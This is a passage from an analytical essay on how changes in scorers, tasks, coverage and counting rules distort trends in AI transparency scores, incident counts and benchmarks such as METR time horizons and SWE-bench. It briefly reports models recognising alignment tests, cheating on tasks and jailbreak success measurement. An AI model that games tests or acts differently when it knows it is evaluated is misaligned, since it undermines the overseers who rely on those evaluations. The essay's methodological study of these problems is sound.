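| All 13 companies, 2025 | 40.7 | −8.5 |

About 11 of the 17 points come from the change in which companies were scored. The five that left had averaged 63, and the four newcomers averaged 21.5. The newcomers' arrival is not evidence that any company became more secretive. Their low scores still matter, because DeepSeek and Alibaba have become important developers and an average without them would make the industry look more transparent than it is.

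A change in who wrote the companies' reports may explain much of the remaining 6-point fall. All nine companies scored in both years wrote their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to compile the reports for Anthropic and Mistral. The average score of the other seven fell only about 2 points, from 56.0 to 54.1.

Across all 13 companies, reports written by the companies themselves averaged 54 points and those written by the researchers averaged 25. Wan and colleagues think this is mainly because companies can add information that outsiders cannot find, but also because companies that decline to write a report tend to be less open anyway. To check, they compared scores on six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something anyone could find, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The companies that wrote reports averaged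 4.6 points out of six and the others 3.5. Six indicators are too few for a precise answer, but the smaller gap suggests that both explanations are partly right. Mistral's score fell by 37 points partly because anyone could download its 2024 flagship model but not its 2025 one.

The effect of the revised indicators is the hardest to estimate. Many became stricter. For example, a company used to get a point for clearly describing several of its model's capabilities, but now it has to list the ones it specifically trained the model for in the later stages of training. Other indicators became easier to satisfy, because a company can now get some points by explaining that it lacks the information and naming the firm that has it, such as its cloud provider.

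The two-bracket split needs the 2024 companies' score on the 2025 indicators, which is missing. Rescoring the old reports could provide a partial estimate, but companies wrote those reports before the 55 new indicators existed. Revising the index turned the 2024 and 2025 averages into a splice, though revision is not a fault in itself. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the Human Development Index went through several revisions and is still among the most trusted measures of its kind.

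Comparing a company's individual disclosures from year to year avoids this problem. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta described the kinds of behaviour it restricted in Llama 2 but published nothing similar for Llama 4.

Five of the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years also scored lower in 2025. Their average held up only because IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16. The evidence therefore supports a real decline at some leading companies, especially Meta and OpenAI, but not a 17-point decline across the industry.

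Scores may rise in the next edition. European Union law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Wan and colleagues matched some of the 2025 indicators to the official template for that summary. If scores on those indicators rise while the indicators' wording stays the same, companies really will be disclosing more.

### How two databases count incidents

The AI Incident Database opened in 2020. Its editors define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and the editors decide whether it describes a new incident, belongs to an existing one or falls outside the definition. They file each incident under the date of the event rather than the date of submission, so the series starts in 2012 and totals for past years keep changing.

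The editors have had to adjust the categories over time. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposed a separate category, "issues", for risks that have not yet caused a harmful event, and another, "variants", for repeats of very similar incidents. If a thousand people fall for the same kind of fake video, the database could list a thousand incidents or one, depending on such rules.

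The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the automated AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. A news service supplies articles grouped by event, and language models classify each event as an incident, a hazard that could plausibly lead to an incident, or unrelated news. The system processes articles in a moving four-day window, so it may count an event again when newspapers return to it weeks later.

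*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI Incident Database, which then contained 1,460 incidents, with the OECD monitor, which contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

The AI Index takes its yearly incident totals from the AI Incident Database. Its 2026 edition reports fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. According to the security website RockCyber, the previous edition described the 2024 figure as a 56.4% increase, which implies about 149 incidents in 2023. The OECD monitor's count also climbed, to a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026.

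### What can raise a count

A harm enters these databases only if someone notices it, blames an AI system and reports it, and the database's maintainers then find and accept the report. A change at any of these steps can raise or lower the total.

Press coverage has the most obvious effect on incident counts. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database draws mainly on news and trade media. Mengesha and colleagues say that sudden, dramatic harms to English speakers are the most likely to be recorded, while slow or widely spread harms are often missed. If editors assign more reporters to AI, the databases will record a larger share of the same harms.

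Coverage and counting rules can greatly inflate a trend in incident counts. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but most were repeats, reports of lawsuits or general articles about the problem. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, an increase of two cases compared with a nearly tenfold rise in entries.

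The incident count also depends on how many people submit reports and how they find them. The AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named people had sent in 84% of them. Most of these people submit articles they happen to read, but some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search the foreign press. A few more volunteers who actively search could raise the incident count noticeably, although many submissions only add an article to an incident already in the database.

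Incidents added to a database after the year ends can distort growth in either direction. Suppose a database lists 300 incidents for last year when that year ends, and late additions eventually raise the count to 360. This year's early count is 330 and will eventually reach 396. Comparing the two early counts, or the two final ones, gives a 10% rise. Comparing this year's early count with last year's final one gives an 8% fall, and comparing this year's final count with last year's early one gives a 32% rise.

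The AI Index warns that past totals keep changing, yet its 2026 edition gives 233 incidents for 2024, the same as the 2025 edition. If the 2026 edition reused the old figure, both totals are early counts, and later revisions do not distort the 55% rise to 362.

A new classifier could have a similar effect on the OECD monitor's count. Suppose 10,000 news events pass through the monitor in a month, of which 300 are real incidents. An old classifier that catches 80% of the real incidents and wrongly accepts 1% of the other 9,700 events would produce a count of 337. A new one that catches 90% and wrongly accepts 2% would produce a count of 464, which is 38% higher, from the same events.

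People also disagree about how to classify incidents. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) warns that reviewers with different backgrounds label incidents and harms differently, and recommends regular audits of the databases. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the database's editors treat deciding what counts as an AI incident as a basic difficulty of the work.

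The totals may still be too low. Stanford HAI notes that human review improves the AI Incident Database's records but slows additions, and that the database's coverage leans towards English-language media. Mengesha and colleagues think that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably understates most kinds of harm. If a database captures a rising share of harms, its count can be far too low every year and still exaggerate growth.

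### From totals to rates

Mengesha and colleagues, who include the AI Incident Database's founder, Sean McGregor, warn that raw counts mix three things: how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how much of the harm gets reported. In symbols,

recorded incidents = use × harms per use × share recorded

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the point.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
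|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 300 million |
| Harms per million users | 10 | 5 |
| Actual harms | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share recorded | 10% | 12% |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 180 |

The count rises by 80% although each user is half as likely to come to harm. Dividing recorded incidents by the number of users corrects only part of the error. The recorded rate falls from 1 to 0.6 per million users between the first year and the second, a drop of 40% rather than the true 50%, because reporting improved at the same time.

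The falling rate is the better guide to whether the product has become safer to use, but a government planning help for victims also needs to know that actual harms rose from 1,000 to 1,500.

Each kind of harm needs its own measure of use, such as miles driven for self-driving cars or people targeted for deepfake scams, and the right measure is often hard to find. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 300 million in January 2025 to about 850 million in December, much faster than the 55% rise in recorded incidents. Dividing incidents by ChatGPT users would make little sense, however, because the database also covers self-driving cars and deepfake scams, and a scammer's victim need not use AI at all. Mengesha and colleagues concluded that public data were too poor to establish a trend for AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

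They did produce an estimate for chatbots and self-harm in the United States. Conversations in which users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from roughly 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of bad responses therefore rose by two thirds, while the rate fell from 60% to 33%.

This estimate relies heavily on data from OpenAI. The falling rate comes from the company's own tests of difficult conversations. In those tests, about 60% of responses from the model in use until July 2025 were undesirable, compared with about 8% from the model in use from October. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that the tests reflected real conversations and that other companies' chatbots had improved equally. After allowing roughly for uncertainty in the figures, they gave a 59% probability that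 use had risen while the rate of harm had not, and a 10% probability that both had risen. In the remaining 32% of cases, the change was too small to classify.

Surveys can also provide a rate, because they count respondents who report no harm. In a survey of business leaders by the AI Index and the consulting firm McKinsey, the share of organisations that had experienced an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among organisations with incidents, the share reporting three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The survey excluded China and covers only harms that companies notice, so it cannot replace the incident databases. But it suggests that incidents became more frequent at affected companies while the share of companies affected stayed the same.

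### What an imperfect count can reveal

Defenders of the incident databases can reply that the databases were never meant mainly to estimate a rate. McGregor started the AI Incident Database to help developers avoid repeating past mistakes, and modeled it on aviation accident reports. One well-documented case can be enough for that purpose, because it proves that a kind of harm can happen and often shows how. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* argues similarly for keeping reports that don't meet the definition of an incident, since they still show where AI could do harm.

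The AI Index's examples of incidents from 2025 include a scam that used deepfake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to persuade fans that they were in a relationship with him. Another example is a set of copies of a bankrupt fabric retailer's website that took shoppers' payment details. A bank or a consumer agency can act on such reports without knowing whether the yearly total of incidents is accurate.

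The self-harm cases show that a small incident count can reveal a serious problem but not its scale. Mengesha and colleagues found two self-harm entries for 2024 in the AI Incident Database, both about individual suicides. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is more than a million people a week.

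## How to tell a measurement change from a model change

The six cases differ in what changed, how people noticed it and how much of the trend was left afterwards.

| Case | What changed | Effect on the score | How people found it | Did the trend survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity scores | Jigsaw updated the scorer | Mostly down: GPT-2's toxicity probability fell from 0.52 to 0.25 | Rescoring saved outputs | Several detoxification methods still worked, but some gaps between methods vanished |
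| Jailbreak success rates | Judges and numbers of attempts | Up or down: Llama 2 scored 45% with keyword matching and 10% with a rubric | Applying several judges to the same responses | Not across papers; a decline within one study is more credible |
| METR's time horizons | Tasks and harness | Down for older models, up for newer ones: the doubling time since 2023 went from 165 to 131 days | Rerunning 14 models | Yes, but its speed is uncertain |
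| SWE-bench Verified | Answers leaked, and some tests were faulty | Leaks up, faults down: the top entry of October 2025 scored 78.8% on all tasks and 74.7% on probably clean ones | Auditing tasks, questioning models and isolating clean tasks | Yes up to October 2025; later gains are less certain |
| Alignment tests | Models trained on similar scenarios or recognised the test | Down: such training cut Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour from 22% to about 1%, but not in other situations | Auditing other situations and suppressing awareness | Partly: other audits improved too, but less neatly |
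| Transparency scores and incident counts | Companies covered, indicators, and who gathered or reported information | The index fell 17 points, about 11 of them from the list of companies; self-harm entries rose from 8 to 77, but individual cases from 1 to 3 | Following the same companies and removing duplicates | Some leading companies did disclose less; the incident trend is unclear |

A forecaster mainly needs to know whether a measurement change shifts every model's score by the same amount. Suppose a new scorer adds 5 points to every model. A chart that joins old scores to new ones will show a false jump, but subtracting 5 points from the new scores removes it. Now suppose the scorer adds 1 point to a model from 2023 and 9 points to one from 2026. Even if every model is rescored with the new scorer, the rise between these two will be 8 points larger than it was under the old one, and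 subtracting the same number from every score won't correct it.

In the notation of the first section, with A the older model and B the newer one, the change in the measured rise is

[f2(B) − f1(B)] − [f2(A) − f1(A)]

The interaction between the measurement change and the model change is zero when the measurement change shifts both models' scores by the same amount. Estimating it requires testing at least one old model and one new model with both the old and new measurements, because testing only one model shows the size of the shift but not whether it differs between models.

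METR's new tasks changed the slope of the trend because they lowered older models' horizons and raised newer ones'. The leaks in SWE-bench Verified had a more even effect, adding about 4 points to both early and late scores. But if a 2023 model scored 10% on all tasks, the top entry of October 2025 scored about 8 times as high on all tasks and about 13 times as high on the tasks without leaks. A measurement change can therefore shift scores by the same number of points and still change the ratios between them, so a forecaster has to check its effect on the scale used for the trend.

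### Rescoring and rerunning

Rescoring saved outputs is the strongest check, because only the scorer changes. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how harnesses affect safety scores, first used keyword rules to detect refusals. The researchers later gave the same 11,622 responses to a language-model judge. The two scorers agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.35 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). Switching scorers changed one apparent effect on DeepSeek V3.2 from a fall of 14.2 points to a rise of 3.6.

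Even an unchanged judge can label the same response differently on a second run. When the researchers reran the same judge on 10,870 responses, 98.3% of the labels matched. A score could therefore move by up to 1.7 points even with the same scorer.

Rescoring cannot show which scorer is right, and it requires the old outputs. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own jailbreak experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough to reanalyse. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish results for every item alongside the totals, where law and ethics allow. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend including the date of scoring, and advise readers to assume that scores are out of date if the outputs have not been released.

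Rerunning old models also covers changes in tasks, prompts and tools. It is a weaker check because the models write new answers, so their scores can change by chance. It also takes more work. METR makes six runs per task, roughly 1,000 runs in all, and typically needs at least one or two weeks for each model.

A rerun on enough tasks can reveal effects too small to see on any one of them. When METR (2026) compared its two harnesses on the old tasks, hardly any tasks showed a significant difference, but average scores were higher under Vivaria on 51 tasks and under Inspect on 31.

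A rerun also has to use the right model. In the scaffolding study, all 2,000 responses labelled as Gemini 3 Pro's on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) actually came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. An earlier forum post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, reported that the six models resisted sycophancy 29.2% of the time on average. Without the mislabelled responses, the average is 33.8%.

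The same post describes a joint exercise in 2024 in which American, British and Singaporean government institutes ran one mathematics benchmark on one model. They used the same style of prompt but got different results, which they traced to output limits and to how their software extracted the answers. It is therefore safer to run the old and new models in the same setup than to compare a new run with another team's old one.

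### Fresh items and transcripts

If models have seen a test's questions, rescoring and rerunning will reproduce the inflated scores. Fresh or private questions can reveal the inflation, but only if they are as hard as the originals. Researchers can compare the difficulty using a model that could not have seen either set. Suppose that model scores 40% on the original questions and 38% on the fresh ones, while a newer model scores 90% and 84%. About 2 points of the newer model's 6-point drop probably reflect harder questions, and the other 4 might come from having seen the originals.

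This subtraction assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which may not be true of models so far apart in ability. Fresh items also do not prevent evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise a new test as a test.

Reading transcripts is the best way to find out why a score moved. For example, it revealed that in some jailbreaks counted as successful, the model had only translated the request. In the scaffolding study, a bug in the program that extracted answers created a false gap of 48 points on a test of factual knowledge. The scores looked normal, and the researchers found the bug only by comparing raw responses with their marks.

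Transcripts are weak evidence of how often something happens. If someone reads 100 randomly chosen transcripts and finds no fault, the true fault rate could still be as high as 3% (with 95% confidence). Reading only flagged runs, as METR mostly does, is an efficient way to find cheating, but it is also weak evidence of how often cheating happens. Transcripts also cannot show that a model is aware of being tested if the model does not say so.

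### Comparing independent measures

A flaw in one test is unlikely to appear at the same time in another test with different tasks, scorers and makers. Agreement between tests is therefore evidence of a real trend, although we can't use it to measure the error in any one test.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks
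- the logarithm of METR's time horizons, from the TH1.1 suite
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It measured how well each curve predicted later models' results, then added one more data point and repeated the test. It judged the curves mainly by their prediction error over the next six months, which penalises a flexible curve that matches the past closely but forecasts badly.

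One of the four steps Epoch AI took to prepare the data guards against a measurement effect. When companies release models more often, progress can look faster merely because the chart has more points.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration rather than a single straight line from 2023. The best fit was one line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the study does not establish a precise growth rate.

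WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The measure also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

The three measures that agree are only partly independent. METR uses its own tasks and scoring programs, so a faulty mathematics question elsewhere cannot affect its horizons. But all three measures focus on programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and companies can easily train models by rewarding correct ones. If companies focused their training on such work, all three measures would rise even if progress in other areas stayed the same.

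Agreement between measures is much stronger evidence of a real change when their errors are independent. Suppose each of four measures has a 20% chance of showing an acceleration that did not happen. The chance that at least three do so is about 3% if their errors are independent, but 20% if three of them always err together. Shared measurement errors are fairly unlikely in Epoch AI's result, so the acceleration in programming and mathematics is probably real. The study is much weaker evidence about work that software cannot grade.

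### Testing for a break

When nobody can rescore or rerun the old models, an analyst can still look for a sudden change in the data at the date of a new test version. One common way is to fit

y = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D

Here y is the score, t is the model's release date and T is the date of the version change. D is 0 for scores before the change and 1 for scores after it. The old trend is a + bt, where a sets its level and b is its slope. At T, the trend jumps by c and its slope changes by d, so the new slope is b + d.

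Suppose scores rose by 10 points a year until a new version of the test appeared at the start of 2026, then jumped by 8 points and rose by 15 points a year. The fit gives a jump of c = 8 and a change in slope of d = 5. We would expect a version that shifts all models' scores equally to cause a jump but no change in slope. A change in slope could mean that the new version favours newer models, or that progress really sped up.

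The test fails when new models and a new version are introduced together. Let M be 1 for a new generation of models and 0 for older ones, and let m be the real improvement from the new generation. The jump then contains cD + mM. If every new model took the new version and every old model took the old one, D and M are always equal, and we can estimate only the sum c + m. A jump of 12 points could be all measurement change, all progress, or 20 points of progress partly offset by a new version that is 8 points harder. Adding more models with the same pairing would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not separate c from m.

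Rerunning an old model on the new version solves the problem, because that result has D = 1 and M = 0. With such reruns, and with D marking the version instead of the date, the same equation can separate a uniform shift from one that grows with release date. Two models are enough to detect a change in slope but not to measure it well. For METR's January revision, the estimated change in slope depends heavily on whether the newer of the two is GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5.

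Without overlap models, the test is most useful when the version change falls between major releases and models from several companies jump at once. Repeating the fit with false dates also helps. If jumps of the same size appear at dates when nothing changed, the jump at T is weak evidence of a measurement effect. Few charts have enough points for this. With only two models after T, c and d can be fitted perfectly, which leaves no way to judge the error.

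Epoch AI's two lines for reasoning and ordinary models have much the same form, with D marking the type of model, and the same weakness. Over the same few months, companies began using more computation to answer each question, relied more on reinforcement learning, and trained models to write out their reasoning. The fit can show that progress sped up around then, but not which of these changes was responsible.

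### Trying every reasonable analysis

A break or a trend may also depend on the analyst's choices, such as which models to leave out. One way to check is to run the analysis with every combination of reasonable choices and see whether the result holds. *Safety Under Scaffolding* did this and also preregistered its hypotheses and main analysis, which means the researchers put them on public record before collecting data.

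The study gave each of six models 2,617 questions in each of four setups. This produced 62,808 observations, of which 60,112 remained after exclusions. The questions came from four benchmarks. TruthfulQA covers misconceptions, BBQ covers social bias, a third covers sycophancy, and the fourth, a combined set, tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

| Setup | Share of safe answers, all benchmarks |
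|---|---|
| Direct question | 75.9% |
| ReAct: the model can use simple tools in a loop | 75.1% |
| Critic: a second copy of the model reviews the answer | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce: the model splits the question, answers the parts and combines them | 68.6% |

The main set of 18 specifications varied the benchmarks, the models and the treatment of answers that the software could not read. Map-reduce lowered the score significantly in all 18. A wider exploratory set had 384 specifications. Of the 256 that included map-reduce, 249 showed a lower score, and the drop was significant in 233. The critic's effect was much less stable. It lowered the score by 0.8 points in the main analysis, but about 74% of specifications in the exploratory set showed a significant improvement. A paper that reported only one specification could therefore have concluded either that the critic raised the score or that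 it lowered it.

Specifications that reuse the same data do not confirm a result independently, and they cannot reveal a flaw they all share. The map-reduce result held in every main specification, even though much of it came from the test format. When a model split up a multiple-choice question, the parts usually left out the answer options. Restoring the options for 200 questions recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models and none for a fifth, Llama 4.

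One comparison used multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. On sycophancy, the average score was 33.7% with multiple choice and 53.3% with open answers. GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 57% to 42% with multiple choice but lost by 60% to 75% with open answers. A language model judged the open answers, while a simple program marked the multiple-choice ones, so the change of scorer may account for part of the gap.

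The study's own figures also changed. The gap between formats on BBQ was 16.2 points in the forum post but 4.8 in the revised paper, because the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3%. Preregistration did not prevent this, but it lets readers see where the researchers departed from their plan. The paper lists nine departures, including a different statistical model and far fewer specifications than planned.

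### Which results developers publish

In the scaffolding study, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in results, while the choice of setup explained only 0.5%. It therefore matters who chose the benchmarks on a chart. Developers decide which results to announce and can change the selection with each model.

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared with only one model. Even the most popular, the mathematics contest AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks that it had created.

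Reporting only the best results can make safety appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a new model is exactly as safe as the last one, and chance moves its score on each of ten tests by about 3 points in either direction. If the company announces only the three tests with the largest gains, their average gain will be about 3.2 points. If it does the same for the next equally safe model, safety will appear to improve steadily.

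There are also good reasons to drop a benchmark. Once every model scores 98%, the results no longer distinguish between them. A benchmark can also be flawed, and OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified after finding faults in it. Baack and colleagues cannot show how benchmark selection changed from year to year, since their data cover only 2025. They also left out system cards, where companies publish many of their safety results.

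A test that stays in use can also be a poor choice. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists accuracy on BBQ as the only measure of bias for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and as one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores on BBQ's clear questions largely track general capability, so a rise in overall accuracy may be weak evidence about bias.

The best defence against spurious trends is a list of tests that someone other than the developer fixed in advance and ran on every model. If there is no such list, a reader can compare a company's latest announcement with the previous one and look for independent results on any test the latest one leaves out.

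### A checklist for published charts

- Did one version of the scorer mark every point? If the chart gives no version or scoring date, treat small differences as unexplained.
- Did every model get the same tasks, harness, settings and number of attempts? A shared label such as "attack success rate" is not enough, because *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, found that familiar names often cover different judges and ways of combining results.
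- Does a jump or bend coincide with a new version of the test?
- Did anyone measure at least one old model and one new model under both versions?
- Could the newer models have trained on the questions or on something similar, or have recognised the test?
- Has anyone read a random sample of transcripts from both old and new models?
- Does a test with different tasks, a different scorer and a different maker show the same trend?
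- Who chose the benchmarks, and which ones has the developer stopped reporting?

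## Correcting a trend and forecasting from it

After finding a measurement change, a forecaster has to put the old and new scores on one scale before drawing a trend through them. People who run school tests have worked on this problem for decades and learned a lot from an American reading test that went wrong in 1986.

### The reading scores of 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American schoolchildren to track their performance over the years. Its reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds were far lower in 1986 than in 1984. According to *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988), the drop was apparently the first such abnormal result in NAEP's 18-year history, and it delayed the results by at least four months.

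*The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control. It also noted that 13-year-olds had improved slightly, which made a general collapse in reading less plausible. The remaining possible explanations were changes to the test and to how staff gave it, but the existing data could not show how much these mattered. In the notation of the first section, NAEP had f1 for the 1984 pupils and f2 for the 1986 pupils, and neither group had taken both versions.

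In 1988 NAEP therefore gave the old and new booklets to comparable groups of pupils, so any large gap between the groups had to come from the booklets. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) reports the analysis. According to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), the researchers concluded that most of the fall probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. A slight decline between 1984 and 1986 remained at all three ages, and by 1988 pupils were back at the 1984 level. NAEP still did not fully understand the 1986 results and left them out of its trend report.

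Zwick and colleagues summed up their lesson as "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They advised NAEP to use new questions for long-range trends only after those questions had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

Choosing which results to check can also bias a correction. Education Week (1988) quoted the complaint that an assessment isn't doing much good if people look for other explanations whenever it produces a surprise. NAEP investigated a fall in scores that nobody believed. A false rise of the same size, in a year when everyone expected pupils to improve, might have been added to the trend without investigation. AI forecasters can guard against this by running the same checks on results they expected.

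### Linking with models, questions or a curve

The simplest way to link two versions of a test is to use overlap models. If x is a model's score on the old version and y its score on the new one, an analyst can fit

y = a + b·x

and use the line to convert the scores of models that took only the old version. If b is 1, the new version adds the same amount, a, to every score. Any other value of b means that the change also stretches or shrinks the differences between models. Two overlap models always fit such a line perfectly, so it takes at least three to see how wrong the conversion might be.

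When no model took both versions of a test, the questions they share can also be used to correct for the change. Suppose last year's best model scored 50% on the old version and this year's scored 70% on the new one, but on the 40 questions that appear in both, they scored 50% and 60%. This suggests an improvement of about 10 points, with the other 10 coming from easier new questions.

The big international school tests depend on this method. *Estimating Linking Error in PIRLS* gives the example of an eighth-grade mathematics test whose 2007 and 2011 editions shared 126 questions. The OECD, which runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, requires that there be enough shared questions to cover each subject and that they keep their measurement properties over time. NAEP's 1984 questions failed the second condition when they appeared in a new context.

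For AI, overlap models are usually safer than shared items. A model with fixed weights learns nothing between tests, whereas public questions can leak into the training data of newer models. If the new model in the example had memorised some of the 40 shared questions, its true score on them would be below 60%, and the real improvement would be less than 10 points.

Item response theory (IRT) can link many tests at once. It gives each model an ability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, and predicts the score from the gap between them:

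score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise as ability passes the difficulty of the test. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, a model two units above scores 88%, and a model one unit below scores 27%.

This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Say an old model scored 50% on an easy test and a new one scored 73% on a hard test. A third model took both and got 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. That puts it two units above the easy test and one unit below the hard one, so the tests are three units apart. The new model is one unit above the hard test and the old model is level with the easy one, so the new model is four units above the old. This comparison depends entirely on the third model. If it had scored 20% on the hard test instead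 of 27%, the gap between the old and new models would have been 4.4 units.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this formula to dozens of benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and included only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. These scores cover fewer than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so most comparisons between distant models rely on several other models in between.

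The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, leaves every predicted score unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1, which gave GPT-5 an ability of 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to its *Methodology*. These two models have no error bars by definition, and the 90% interval for any other model is for its position relative to them.

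A change of anchors is harmless, because anyone can convert the old numbers exactly. New data cause more trouble, because a model's ECI may shift slightly when other results are added, even if its own have not changed, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns. A forecaster who compares this year's ECI for a new model with last year's ECI for an old one is therefore combining two versions of the series that may differ slightly. Downloading the whole series on the same day avoids this problem.

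The index can't correct faults in the scores it combines. Ho and colleagues note that scores from outside sources generally come from different harnesses. Averaging many benchmarks reduces the effect of a fault in one of them, but if newer models tend to get better harnesses on all of them, some of the gain from those harnesses will appear in the index as ability.

There is some evidence that the index measures something useful. In a linear fit, ability accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons (R² = 0.85). Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison, the median R² was 0.62. Ho and colleagues also found that extending the trend in the best models' abilities from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated their abilities over the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived just then.

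### A worked example from METR's table

Readers can work through a correction by hand using METR's comparison of its TH1 and TH1.1 suites. The first GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, 986 days later. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between their time horizons, and dividing 986 days by the number of doublings gives the doubling time.

| Series | GPT-4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Doublings | Doubling time |
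|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old suite for both | 5.4 minutes | 289 minutes | 5.7 | 172 days |
| New suite for both | 3.5 minutes | 320 minutes | 6.5 | 151 days |
| Splice: old suite, then new | 5.4 minutes | 320 minutes | 5.9 | 167 days |

These figures differ from METR's fitted doubling times of 165 and 131 days because they use only the first and last models. Splicing distorts the trend far more over a short period than it does here, where the spliced figure falls between the two proper comparisons. GPT-5 came out 109 days before Claude Opus 4.5. The doubling time between them is 102 days on the old suite and 188 days on the new one, but combining GPT-5's horizon of 138 minutes on the old suite with Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes on the new suite gives 90 days. Someone watching only the latest releases would have seen progress about twice as fast as the new suite shows.

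No single constant can convert horizons on METR's old suite to horizons on the new one. METR lists seven models with horizons on both suites, and the ratio of new to old ranges from 0.42 for the November 2023 GPT-4 to 1.55 for GPT-5. The geometric mean of the seven ratios is 0.96, so multiplying every old horizon by it would change little and leave the differences between models uncorrected.

A straight line between the logarithms does better:

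log₂(new horizon) = 1.26 × log₂(old horizon) − 1.53

One doubling on the old suite corresponds to 1.26 doublings on the new one. This matches the ratio of METR's two fitted doubling times, as expected, since both fits use largely the same models. The line can also fill gaps in the series. For example, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a horizon of 173 minutes on the old suite but no figure for the new one in METR's table. The line converts the 173 minutes to about 230 minutes on the new suite.

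The stretch comes almost entirely from the two GPT-4 versions. Without them, the slope is 1.03, so a constant of about 1.23 would link the five models from 2025 fairly well. A forecaster interested only in recent growth could therefore use a much simpler link than one whose chart starts in 2023.

The two fitted doubling times give different forecast dates. A task of 167 hours, roughly a working month, is almost exactly five doublings beyond 320 minutes. That takes about 820 days at the old suite's 165 days per doubling and about 650 days at the new suite's 131. Revising the suite therefore moves the forecast date by more than five months with no change in any model. The 820-day figure combines the old suite's growth rate with the new suite's starting point. Starting from the old suite's 289 minutes gives about 845 days.

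This calculation is not a forecast. It assumes that growth since 2023 continues unchanged, and it starts from a year-old model and an estimate that METR later corrected.

### Measuring ability instead of hours

The GPT-4 horizons are unstable because they are in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found difficulty almost flat. The same reanalysis includes another quantity that forecasters can extrapolate.

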